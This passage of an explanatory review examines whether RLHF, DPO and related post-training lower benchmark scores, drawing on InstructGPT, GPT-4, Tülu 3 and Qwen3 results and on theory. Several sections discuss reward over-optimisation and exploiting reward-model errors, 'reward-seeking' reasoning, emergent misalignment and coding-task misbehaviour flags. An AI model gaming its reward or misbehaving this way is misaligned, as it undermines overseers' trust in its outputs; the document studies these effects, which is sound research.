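The results are also uncertain because the study used only 100 questions per dataset for the base model, compared with up to 1,000 for text-davinci-002 and every question for text-davinci-003. A score of 80 percent on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, which could explain many of the smaller gaps but not the 12-point gap on laptop reviews with three examples. The study also ranks text-davinci-003 first at semantic matching without examples. Its finding that text-davinci-003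 is worse than text-davinci-002 is consistent with that ranking only if the finding concerns prompts with examples.

### GPT-4's exam scores and calibration

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the base model with the model after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams. The base model averaged 73.7 percent and the RLHF model averaged 74.0 percent. OpenAI concluded that post-training had not substantially changed the model's capability.

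Scores on individual exams changed much more than the average did, with 13 rising and 15 falling. Among American school exams, the AP Chemistry score rose by 13 points and the AP Microeconomics score fell by 13, but these exams are short, so the changes amount to only eight and four questions. The score on the largest exam, a set of 1,080 medical questions, fell from 77.9 to 74.7 percent. That is a drop of about 34 questions, which could be a small real loss or chance.

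An average over exams gives a 25-question mathematics contest the same weight as those 1,080 medical questions. Counting every question equally hardly changes the result, since the RLHF model got only about 7 fewer right out of some 3,300. The finding of no change is therefore solid, at least for this kind of test.

But a large loss was unlikely on this kind of test. The prompts contained solved examples, and the model wrote an explanation before choosing a letter, so it didn't have to guess what form of answer the examiners wanted. OpenAI left out the free-response questions because its way of asking them would probably have favoured a model that follows instructions. GPT-4's published scores on DROP and HellaSwag come from the base model alone, so they don't measure the effect of RLHF. OpenAI also kept the training details secret. It may have mixed ordinary text into RLHF, as it had recommended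 for InstructGPT.

The report does describe one clear loss, in calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers to which it assigns a 70 percent probability are right about 70 percent of the time. OpenAI measured this on part of MMLU, using the probabilities the model assigned to options A to D. The base model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, and post-training made the match much worse.

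A model can become overconfident without any change in its accuracy score. Suppose a model gives its first choice a probability of 70 percent on each of 100 questions and gets 70 right. If training raises all those probabilities to 95 percent without changing which option comes first, the model still gets 70 right but is now badly overconfident. Anyone who uses the probabilities to decide which answers to check would be worse off.

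*Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that when GPT-4 stated its confidence in words or numbers, the stated confidence was much better calibrated than its internal probabilities, even after a standard correction that rescales the probabilities. This suggests that GPT-4 still had some ability to judge when it was likely to be wrong after RLHF. The study tested GPT-4 only after RLHF, so it doesn't show whether stated confidence was better or worse calibrated than the base model's probabilities.

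### Tülu 3: gains from DPO, and a dip in mathematics

Developers of more recent models have published scores after each stage of post-training, which makes it easier to see at which stage performance drops. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports these scores for a model trained from Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model. The DPO stage used pairs that compared the model's own answers with those of other models. The last stage, RLVR, rewarded answers that passed an automatic check.

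| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR | Change from DPO | Change from RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 84.4 | 86.6 | 87.0 | +2.2 | +0.4 |
| PopQA | 55.7 | 55.4 | 55.5 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| BigBenchHard (reasoning) | 88.0 | 88.8 | 88.6 | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| MATH | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 | −3.5 | +7.4 |
| GSM8K | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 | +0.6 | +1.3 |
| HumanEval | 95.7 | 97.2 | 95.9 | +1.5 | −1.3 |
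| HumanEval+ (stricter checks) | 93.3 | 93.9 | 92.9 | +0.6 | −1.0 |
| IFEval (obeying exact instructions) | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 | +2.6 | +1.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (preferred answers) | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 | +19.4 | +1.6 |
| Safety, average of six tests | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 | −2.2 | +1.2 |

With safety tests excluded, DPO raised the average score from 76.3 to 79.0. About four-fifths of that gain comes from AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model chooses the better of two answers. That test measures roughly what preference training aims to improve. Without it, the average rises by only about 0.6 points, so DPO made the answers much more appealing but left the model's other abilities, on average, about the same.

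The exception is MATH, where DPO lowered the score by 3.5 points and RLVR then raised it by 7.4. The RLVR gain is unsurprising, since the training data that Lambert and colleagues released for that stage include mathematics problems. Comparing only the first and last columns would show an improvement in mathematics and miss the drop after DPO. The table has no scores for the base model, so it can't show any losses from supervised fine-tuning.

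It has no DROP scores either, although Lambert and colleagues did run DROP on smaller models, including some from other developers. The fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 model with 72 billion parameters scored 34.2, while the version with 7 billion scored 54.4. This gap more likely comes from the form of the larger model's answers than from worse reading, and the form of answers may also have caused some of InstructGPT's losses.

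### Qwen3's trade-off

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a drop in performance that the developers chose to accept. Their larger models went through four stages after base training. The first was brief supervised fine-tuning on long worked solutions, and the second was reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers. The third was more supervised fine-tuning, which taught the models to answer either with or without reasoning first. The fourth was general reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, including following instructions, using tools and writing answers that people like.

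The scores below are for the 32-billion-parameter model when it reasons before answering. The first were measured after the reinforcement learning on checkable problems.

| Test | After reasoning RL | After second SFT | After general RL | Change from SFT | Change from general RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 (competition mathematics) | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 | −1.9 | −0.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 | −1.2 | −1.5 |
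| GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions) | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| MMLU-Redux (corrected MMLU) | 91.4 | 91.0 | 90.9 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| BFCL (calling software tools) | 69.0 | 68.4 | 70.3 | −0.6 | +1.9 |
| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 | +5.4 | +6.6 |
| Arena-Hard (preferred answers) | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 | +2.6 | +4.4 |
| CounterFactQA (spotting false premises) | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 | +10.9 | +6.8 |

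On AIME'24, about four-fifths of the fall happened during supervised fine-tuning, although the developers had tried to prevent it by using the model's own answers, filtered for quality, as the reasoning examples. General reinforcement learning lowered the score by another half point. That drop could be chance, because AIME'24 has only 30 problems, even though the developers averaged 64 attempts at each. The fall on LiveCodeBench was split more evenly, with slightly more than half coming from general reinforcement learning.

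The developers conjecture that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialised skill at hard problems. The timing supports this. The first column gives the model's scores just after a stage devoted to problems with checkable answers. In the biggest Qwen3 model, that stage raised the AIME'24 score from 70.1 to 85.1. Some decline is unsurprising when training then turns to other tasks, whatever the method.

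Human preferences are at most part of the cause. General reinforcement learning used a reward model trained on people's choices, but it also used fixed rules and a language model that compared answers with a reference. A general loss of mathematical knowledge should have lowered the model's AIME'24 scores both with and without reasoning, but the score without reasoning rose from 28.5 to 31.0 after general reinforcement learning.

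A separate experiment in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* shows that reinforcement learning doesn't have to narrow a model in this way. The developers trained an 8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on mathematics and code only. Its AIME'24 score rose from 55.0 to 67.6, as expected, but its score on GPQA-Diamond's science questions also rose, from 55.6 to 61.3. What the training rewards and the model's state beforehand seem to matter more than whether reinforcement learning is used.

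### Losses at the supervised stage

Some recent losses from supervised fine-tuning are much larger than any in the two tables. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) describes models that learn to reason by writing programs. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 62.9 percent with only a prompt telling it to use tools. After supervised fine-tuning on examples of the new format, it averaged 48.1 percent. Reinforcement learning then raised its average to 78.0. A smaller model fell from 30.2 to 18.1 percent and then rose to 42.7.

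The developers expected the drop because they used the supervised stage to teach the format and left accuracy to the next stage. If they had stopped there, the same results would have looked like a severe alignment tax. A drop after one stage of multi-stage training may be temporary, and its size is a poor guide to the finished model's performance.

Supervised fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior more than preference training does. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) tested the published versions of Olmo 3 on choices between risky options. It found no systematic change from DPO or the reinforcement learning that followed, and it suggests that supervised fine-tuning caused most of the difference between the chat and reasoning versions. The test measures attitudes to risk, so it isn't direct evidence about drops in benchmark scores.

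Some developers now use preference training to restore abilities that a model lost in earlier training. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) describes Qwen3 models that learned Wolof, a West African language, through supervised fine-tuning. The developers then applied DPO, with no Wolof data, to recover the models' general abilities.

### Can the tax be negative?

Some alignment researchers use the term "negative alignment tax" for cases where RLHF makes a model better at standard tests as well as more pleasant to use. They point out that GPT-4 after RLHF is far more useful than the base model, and that developers adopted RLHF eagerly although it began as a safety technique. A method with these benefits can spread without regulation or goodwill. In 2022, Bai and colleagues similarly wrote of "alignment bonuses" and saw little reason to release a model without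 such training.

One reply is that the gains in usefulness and alignment are the same gain counted twice. A base model that ignores a request is neither useful nor aligned, so training it to respond improves both by definition. To find a loss in ability, one would have to look for tasks the base model can do with a good prompt but the trained model can't. Anthropic's programming results are a mild example, since a good prompt improved the original model's performance slightly more than RLHF did.

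Critics also object that raw base models are too weak a baseline. An alignment tax is the performance lost by making a system safe, so they argue that the fair comparison is with a model that had the same training aimed only at usefulness. Bai and colleagues found that usefulness and safety do conflict. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did far worse than chance at predicting which response people would judge less harmful, and the reverse was also true.

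They also found that giving harmlessness ten times as much weight in training made reward models less accurate at predicting the more helpful answer. Accuracy fell by 7.4 percent in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5 percent in one with 52 billion. The effect on the finished assistant could differ, but these figures suggest that training for harmlessness reduces helpfulness and that the reduction shrinks as models grow.

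The critics are right about the definition. The evidence supports a bonus for learning to follow instructions, and Tülu 3 shows that this is separate from safety, where the average fell by 2 points during its DPO stage even as the share of preferred answers rose by 19. But the base model is a reasonable baseline for the narrower question of whether preference training lowers test scores. On the tests developers have reported for large models, the average effect is close to zero or slightly positive.

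### Why these results can't isolate the cause

"The base model" can refer to versions from different points in base training. *Olmo 3* gives scores for three of them. On one test, the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 23.5 to 59.8 during midtraining, a late phase on selected data that increased the total from 5.9 to 6 trillion tokens. The score then fell to 54.4 while the model was learning to handle longer documents. That 5.4-point loss is larger than the one DPO caused in Tülu 3's mathematics score, and it happened before post-training began. Whether post-training appears to raise or lower a score can depend on which of these versions is used as the baseline.

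Test settings can affect scores more than any stage of training. The finished Qwen3-32B scores 81.4 on AIME'24 if it reasons before answering and 31.0 if it doesn't. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reran a range of published models with the same number of attempts, prompt style and dataset versions, and several of the reported differences between models shrank. Scores on some of the tests had also clustered in the mid-90s, leaving little room to show a gain.

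Published stage tables are also biased because developers look at the scores while they are still choosing the recipe. Lambert and colleagues used all the tests in Tülu 3's table to guide their work, and all except AlpacaEval 2 and the safety average are standard measures of knowledge, reasoning, coding or instruction following. If an early version of DPO had lowered the MATH score by 15 points, they would presumably have changed the data or the settings and tried again. The small losses in the table therefore show what careful developers can achieve, not what preference training does when developers aren't tracking those scores, which is closer to what happened with plain RLHF in 2022.

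Comparing one company's successive releases is even less informative. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. The changes behind this improvement ranged from the mix of data in base training to the grading of answers during reinforcement learning. Any difference in the two models' benchmark scores could likewise come from the new data, the new grading or the extra computing power, and readers cannot separate these effects using the published figures.

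## What the training objectives predict

The RLHF objective has an exact solution, so one can work out mathematically how a perfectly trained model would behave and whether it would do worse on benchmarks, without relying on the scores of released models.

### The best model under the RLHF objective

For a single prompt $x$, RLHF looks for the probabilities $\pi(y\mid x)$ that maximise the average reward minus the KL penalty. Written as one sum over all possible answers $y$, the quantity to maximise is

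$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

To find the solution, multiply the reference model's probability for each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

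Rearranging this gives $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z$. If one substitutes that for the reward in the sum, the reference probabilities cancel and the objective becomes

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

The first part doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum is at $\pi=\pi^*$. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes $\pi^*$ as the reference model tilted toward high-reward answers. It adds that nobody computes this solution for a large model by listing every answer, and that PPO only approximates it.

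Suppose the prompt is a factual question. The reference model gives a terse correct answer 60 percent of the time and a longer, equally correct one 40 percent of the time. The reward model scores the terse answer 0 and the longer one 1. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the terse answer keeps its weight of 0.6, while the longer one gets $0.4\times e^{2}$, or about 2.96. Dividing by the total gives 17 percent for the terse answer and 83 percent for the longer one. Other values of $\beta$ give these results:

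| $\beta$ | Terse answer | Longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48% | 52% |
| 1 | 36% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 83% |
| 0.25 | 3% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 0.007% | 99.993% |

If a benchmark accepts only the terse form, the expected score on this question falls from 60 to 17 at a $\beta$ of 0.5, even though the model always answers correctly. The change is more abrupt at temperature 0, which Ouyang and colleagues used to test reading and translation. If the two answers begin with different words, the model always gives the likelier one, so it switches completely from terse to longer once the longer answer's probability passes 50 percent, at a $\beta$ of just under 2.5. The arithmetic would be the same if the longer answer were wrong and people liked it anyway, so the effect on accuracy depends heavily on which errors raters miss.

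As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the optimal model gives only the highest-scoring answer, even when other answers are correct. At InstructGPT's default $\beta$ of 0.02, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds of one answer over another by about 150. Training usually stops long before reaching this extreme. The formula also limits what RLHF can add, because an answer with zero probability under the reference model still has zero probability at the optimum. Language models rarely assign exactly zero, but a long correct solution can be so improbable that the model never produces it during training and so is never rewarded for it.

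The same formula describes how a habit spreads. Take any trait $T$ that some answers have, such as a numbered list, and add up the optimal probabilities of all the answers that have it:

$$\pi^*(T\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(T\mid x)\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[\exp(r/\beta)\mid T\big]}{Z(x)}$$

The trait's share after training depends on how common it was before and on how well the answers that have it score. For example, if a fifth of the reference model's answers use a numbered list, and a reward of 1 rather than 0 goes to half of those answers but only 30 percent of the others, then training with $\beta$ at 0.5 raises the share of answers with lists from 20 to 26 percent. The lists themselves may not have caused the higher reward. Perhaps the model tends to use them when it has more to say, and raters liked the content.

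*Physics of RL*, an essay built on a mathematical toy model, applies similar reasoning to "reward-seeking", in which a model thinks about what will earn reward. In the toy model, this reasoning pattern can come to dominate even if it is rare at first, provided the training tasks are diverse enough. Presumably, a pattern that earns reward on every task is reinforced by all of them, while a task-specific trick is reinforced by only one. The toy model doesn't directly predict test scores, but a habit that spreads this way could appear on a benchmark where it doesn't help.

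### Prompts outside the training set

The calculation so far covers only prompts that occur in training, which are the only ones the RLHF objective averages over. But a language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a change that improves its chat answers can also change its translations, even if training includes no translation prompts. This would not happen if the model kept a separate table of probabilities for each prompt.

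This can happen even when the KL divergence is small. Suppose one weight controls how strongly a model favours long answers, and the model starts at 50 percent long answers on both a chat prompt and a reading question. Training increases the weight enough to multiply the odds of a long answer by 1.65 on the chat prompt. The reading question is four times as sensitive to the weight, so the odds there are multiplied by 7.4. The share of long answers rises to 62 percent on the chat prompt and 88 percent on the reading question. The KL divergence is 0.03 on the chat prompt and 0.33 on the reading question. If the training set contains only the chat prompt, the penalty includes only the 0.03.

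Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, considers a small weight change $\Delta\theta$ and writes the resulting shift in the model's internal state on input $x$ as $J(x)\,\Delta\theta$, where the matrix $J(x)$ measures how sensitive that state is to each weight. Because $J$ varies between inputs, the KL penalty on one set of prompts does not set a fixed limit on the change on other prompts.

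DPO can affect some tasks much more than others. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 549 preference pairs about company filings, adjusting only 0.034 percent of its parameters. Most of the pairs favoured a detailed answer of about 200 words over a shortened one with the facts removed. Yuan tested the model on two tasks whose formats never appeared in the pairs. Accuracy barely changed on the first task, extracting a company's ticker symbol, a section number and a date from a passage, with an average fall of 0.55 points over eight runs. It fell by 30 points on the second, which required the model to sort a query into one of five categories and reply with only the label.

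The model had practised the labels during supervised fine-tuning but had never practised the extraction format, so earlier practice didn't protect the labels. Yuan suggests that the damage depends on how far the required format is from the style the pairs favoured, and a bare label is very different from a 200-word analysis. Three tasks, including one the pairs did cover, are too few to confirm this. At least half of the extraction questions also involved a company and section that appeared in the preference data, which may have helped. The loss function also included a supervised term to keep the preferred answers likely, so the experiment can't show that the preference term alone caused the damage.

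Here too, exact string matching would have falsely suggested a collapse in extraction accuracy. Midway through training, accuracy was 62 percent under that rule but 99 percent when "Item 1" counted as equivalent to "1".

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, 2026) examines why models trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour often start to misbehave in general. The change that produced general misbehaviour achieved a lower training loss than the change that produced only the narrow kind, and was less sensitive to disturbances. Teaching a model only the narrow behaviour required an additional KL loss. These results don't measure lost ability, but they suggest that a broad change can be easier for training to find than one confined to the training topic.

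Existing guarantees about generalisation don't fill this gap. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves bounds on a model's error after RLHF and divides that error into three sources: the limited sample of prompts and answers, the reward model's errors on the new model's answers, and the common practice of cutting off extreme values in the KL penalty. Such bounds apply to new prompts from the same source as the training prompts, so they don't cover a translation benchmark, whose prompts come from a different source.

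Shared weights would explain why InstructGPT scored lower on reading and translation, which were rare among its users' requests. They would also explain why mixing ordinary text into the training helped more than strengthening the KL penalty.

But this account doesn't explain why the side effects should be harmful. Changes to behaviour elsewhere could just as well be improvements, and InstructGPT did gain on RTE, while Anthropic's large models mostly improved. The account also applies to supervised fine-tuning and RLVR, whose objectives cover only their own training prompts too, so they could cause the same kind of damage as training on human preferences. Experiments are needed to determine which method does the most damage in practice, and the answer may depend on the direction in which each one measures KL divergence.

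### When more reward makes the answers worse

A second possible cause of lower task performance is the reward model. It approximates people's judgement imperfectly, and a language model trained against it for long enough will learn to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work in place of people and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels, then used PPO to optimise a language model against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

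The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the proxy score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted the curve

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$$

where $R$ is the gain in gold reward and $d$ measures how far the model has moved from its starting point $\pi_{\text{init}}$. The $\beta$ in this formula is a fitted constant and has nothing to do with the KL penalty's $\beta$. In fact, Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in all but one set of experiments.

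With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, the slope of the curve is $0.5-0.5\log d$. It reaches zero when $\log d=1$, so the gold reward peaks at a $d$ of about 2.7, with a gain of 1.36. The gain falls back to zero when $\log d=2$, at a $d$ of about 7.4. Beyond that, the model's answers are worse than before RLHF as measured by the gold reward, which the training was meant to raise. The KL divergence is about 7.4 at the peak and about 55 where the gain returns to zero. Gao and colleagues chose this curve because it fitted better than the alternatives they tried, but it can't hold very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

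They link $\alpha$ to ordinary noise in the proxy, which wastes some of the optimisation on answers that scored well by luck. They think $\beta$ mostly reflects answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, while $\alpha$ hardly changed. In the example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 would move the peak from 2.7 to 4.5 and raise the best gain from 1.36 to 1.79.

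A KL penalty didn't improve this trade-off. At a given distance from the starting model, the gold score was about the same with or without it, so the penalty acted much like stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their training settings. The formula suggests that fresh preference data would help more. Covering the distance $d$ in $k$ equal steps, with a new reward model trained before each, increases the gain by $\beta d\log k$. In the example, two steps would turn the zero gain at 7.4 into a gain of about 2.6. This assumes that the constants stay the same in each round and that the distances add up, which the study did not test.

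Leaving out the reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences between answers as the true reward. Correcting for answer length changed the curve but didn't prevent the decline.

How much preference data would be enough? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit on the gain in true reward:

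$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ the spread of true rewards among answers, and $p$ the share of answers in the data that are relevant to a given prompt. The proof treats the true rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution. Allowing more divergence helps only until $K$ reaches the logarithm of the amount of data, and after that the model is optimising against errors. The gains from more data also come very slowly. Raising the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, the range that Aouad and colleagues tested, increases the square root of its logarithm by only 40 percent.

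Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, and found that the best achievable gain grew roughly as the formula predicts. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well in several cases, so the exact shape remains uncertain. They picked the best of up to 8,192 sampled answers, or reweighted the samples using the closed-form optimum given earlier, and did no reinforcement learning.

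Over-optimisation is a poor explanation for the InstructGPT losses. It predicts that raters will come to dislike the answers, but they liked plain PPO about as much as PPO-ptx, which kept more of GPT-3's benchmark performance. So on users' prompts, plain PPO can't have gone far past the peak in rater satisfaction. Benchmark scores may follow a similar curve with an earlier peak, which would fit the decline that Ouyang and colleagues saw in their longer training runs. But none of these scaling studies fitted a curve to benchmark scores, so their formulas can't predict the size of an alignment tax.

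### Rare answers with extreme rewards

The KL penalty is supposed to keep a model close to answers that the reward model can judge. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution.

For example, suppose one in a million of the reference model's answers mistakenly receives a reward of 1,000. A new model that gives such answers 1 percent of the time gains 10 points of average reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.08. If instead one in ten billion answers mistakenly receives a reward of 100,000, a new model can gain the same 10 points by giving those answers 0.01 percent of the time, and the divergence falls to about 0.001. When the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, there are always rarer and larger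 errors to exploit, so a model can get an enormous average reward with almost no KL divergence and no real improvement.

Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite for errors that are light-tailed and independent of an answer's true quality. In that case, loosening the penalty raises true quality without limit, provided that true quality is also light-tailed and has no upper bound.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of random or model-written token sequences. Most of the scores looked roughly normal, and one set was ambiguous. When they searched for sequences with unusually high rewards, they found only modest gains, from text so improbable that using it 1 percent of the time would give a KL divergence of about 13. So heavy tails probably don't explain the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues think a more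 likely explanation is a link between the reward model's error and the answer's quality, since the features that a reward model overrates may also make the answer worse.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, deliberately made the tails of the reward distribution heavy by raising the size of each reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign. With the 8th power, a reward of 2 becomes 256, while 0.5 becomes 0.004. The order of the answers stays the same, so the reward model picks the better answer just as often. But when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on these rewards with a KL penalty, its score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed.

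They also tried Rényi divergence, which is related to KL divergence but penalises large increases in an answer's probability more heavily. In the example above, Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 4.6 for both models, so moving to rarer and more extreme answers no longer lowers the penalty for the same gain. With this penalty, the stronger reward model's score usually rose and then levelled off. The pattern was similar when they trained a model to find nonsensical token sequences that a real reward model overrates.

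Zhang and colleagues' experiments show that KL divergence can be a bad measure of how risky a change is. They measured success with another reward model, however, and they don't claim that ordinary reward models have heavy tails. Their experiments also provide no evidence about lost reading or translation ability.

### Theories of the alignment tax

Young's theory of the alignment tax assumes that a model represents safety and each capability as directions in its internal state, a list of $d$ numbers. Training shifts this state by a vector $\delta$ of length at most $B$, a limit that stands for the KL penalty. The gain in safety is the component of $\delta$ along the safety direction $v$, and the change in a capability is the component along that capability's direction $c$.

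With $\phi$ for the angle between the two directions, the largest safety gain $\Delta_S$ for a given change in capability $\Delta_C$ is

$$\Delta_S=\Delta_C\cos\phi+\sin\phi\,\sqrt{B^2-\Delta_C^2}$$

If the directions are at right angles, training can use the whole budget for safety without changing the capability. At 60 degrees, the largest safety gain with no change in capability is 87 percent of $B$, and at 30 degrees it is 50 percent. Young defines the tax rate for a capability as $\cos^2\phi$, which is 0.25 at 60 degrees. In principle, one could measure these angles before training to predict which abilities are at risk.

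However, the definition squares the cosine, which removes its sign, so angles of 60 and 120 degrees have the same tax rate. At 60 degrees, a shift directly along the safety direction raises the capability by half of $B$, and at 120 degrees it lowers it by the same amount. Young describes an angle of zero as an unavoidable trade-off, but under the formula safety and capability rise together at that angle. The rate measures how strongly the two are linked, and one also needs the sign of the cosine to know whether improving safety lowers or raises capability.

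The theory also makes a prediction about size. If a model represents unrelated features in random directions, some overlap by chance because there is limited room. With $m$ capabilities that have no real connection to safety, these overlaps add about $m/d$ to the total tax rate, on top of a part $\tau_0$ that comes from real connections:

$$\tau\approx\tau_0+\frac{m}{d}$$

For 100 such capabilities, the accidental part is 0.1 when $d$ is 1,000 and 0.01 when $d$ is 10,000. It doesn't shrink if the number of capabilities grows as fast as $d$. The other part, $\tau_0$, remains at any size. Young gives the example of persuasive writing, which may use the same skills as manipulation.

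This agrees with Anthropic's finding that RLHF hurt only small models, but not with InstructGPT, where the drop in SQuADv2 performance from plain RLHF grew with model size. Neither result properly tests the theory, because nobody measured the angles. Young reports no experiments and points out that several earlier findings fit the theory but would also fit many others. The theory could also explain Yuan's results if the label task were at a less favourable angle than extraction, but Yuan did not measure the angles either.

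The theory's most important weakness in explaining benchmark losses is that it uses a single average shift for all inputs. The KL penalty limits the shift on training prompts, but benchmark scores depend on the shift on benchmark questions. Treating the two shifts as equal leaves out the effect of shared weights described above, as Young acknowledges.

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works with the weights instead. It treats safety training as a new task that can cause forgetting of older ones, and defines the tax as the drop in evaluation score after safety training. A small weight change $\Delta\theta$ changes the loss on an older task by approximately $g\cdot\Delta\theta$, where $g$ is the gradient of that loss, so a change at right angles to $g$ leaves the older task almost unaffected. This method needs no assumption about safety directions,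 but the approximation gets worse as the steps add up, and the method protects only tasks whose gradients one can estimate.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) defines the tax more broadly, as the capability lost in bringing a model to a fixed level of safety. This makes comparisons fairer, since a method that loses two points and achieves little safety isn't necessarily better than one that loses four. In the paper's toy model, larger models develop new failures, and correcting them uses up part of the capability gained from growth. The share left over rises with size if the burden of corrections grows more slowly than capability, and shrinks if it grows faster. The paper stresses that this capability budget is a concept and that real corrections don't reserve particular weights.

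*Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) uses "alignment tax" to mean a trade-off between models of different sizes. Below a certain size, models that reason better are less truthful, while above it reasoning and truthfulness improve together. If the next larger model gains four points in reasoning and loses two in truthfulness, the paper's measure is −0.5. This pattern could occur without preference training, so a tax in this sense is not evidence that RLHF lowers scores.

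## What human raters reward

Raters tend to favour long, confident and agreeable answers, and in one set of experiments they approved more wrong answers after RLHF than before it. But raters also favour correct answers when they can recognise them. The studies of raters explain how ratings can rise when accuracy doesn't, but they explain much less well why test scores fell.

### Disagreement and instructions

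The raters who compared answers for InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues considered quite high. Raters choosing at random would agree half the time. If every pair has a better answer and each rater independently picks it with the same probability, 72.6 percent agreement means that a rater picks the better answer about 84 percent of the time. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons judged by only one rater each, so under these assumptions about one in six of those judgments would favor the worse answer.

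Random mistakes largely cancel out over tens of thousands of comparisons, but the reward model learns mistakes that most raters share as if they were real preferences. Ouyang and colleagues found that raters had a lot in common. Reward models trained on four-fifths of the raters correctly predicted those raters' choices 72.4 percent of the time and the remaining raters' choices 69.6 percent of the time.

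Raters share some preferences because of the instructions they are given. When someone asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately, and listed several unpredictable factors before mentioning that the pumpkin might break. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT hedges like this partly because they told raters to reward humility about what one knows. They didn't test this by changing the instruction. If they are right, this is one way that training on ratings can lower scores, since a benchmark that expects a short answer would penalise this reply.

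The raters' standard also changed during the project. When helpfulness conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, they prioritized helpfulness in the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

### Length

A preference for long answers could lower scores on tests like DROP, where a correct full sentence earns only part of the credit. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of RLHF's benefit comes from length. They applied PPO to 7-billion-parameter Llama models using three sets of preferences: people's judgements of answers to general questions, votes on technical answers from Stack Exchange, and synthetic preferences between replies in conversations. On the general questions, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. Among answers of similar length, 2 percent of the gain in reward remained on the general questions,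 27 percent on the conversations, and 53 percent on the technical questions.

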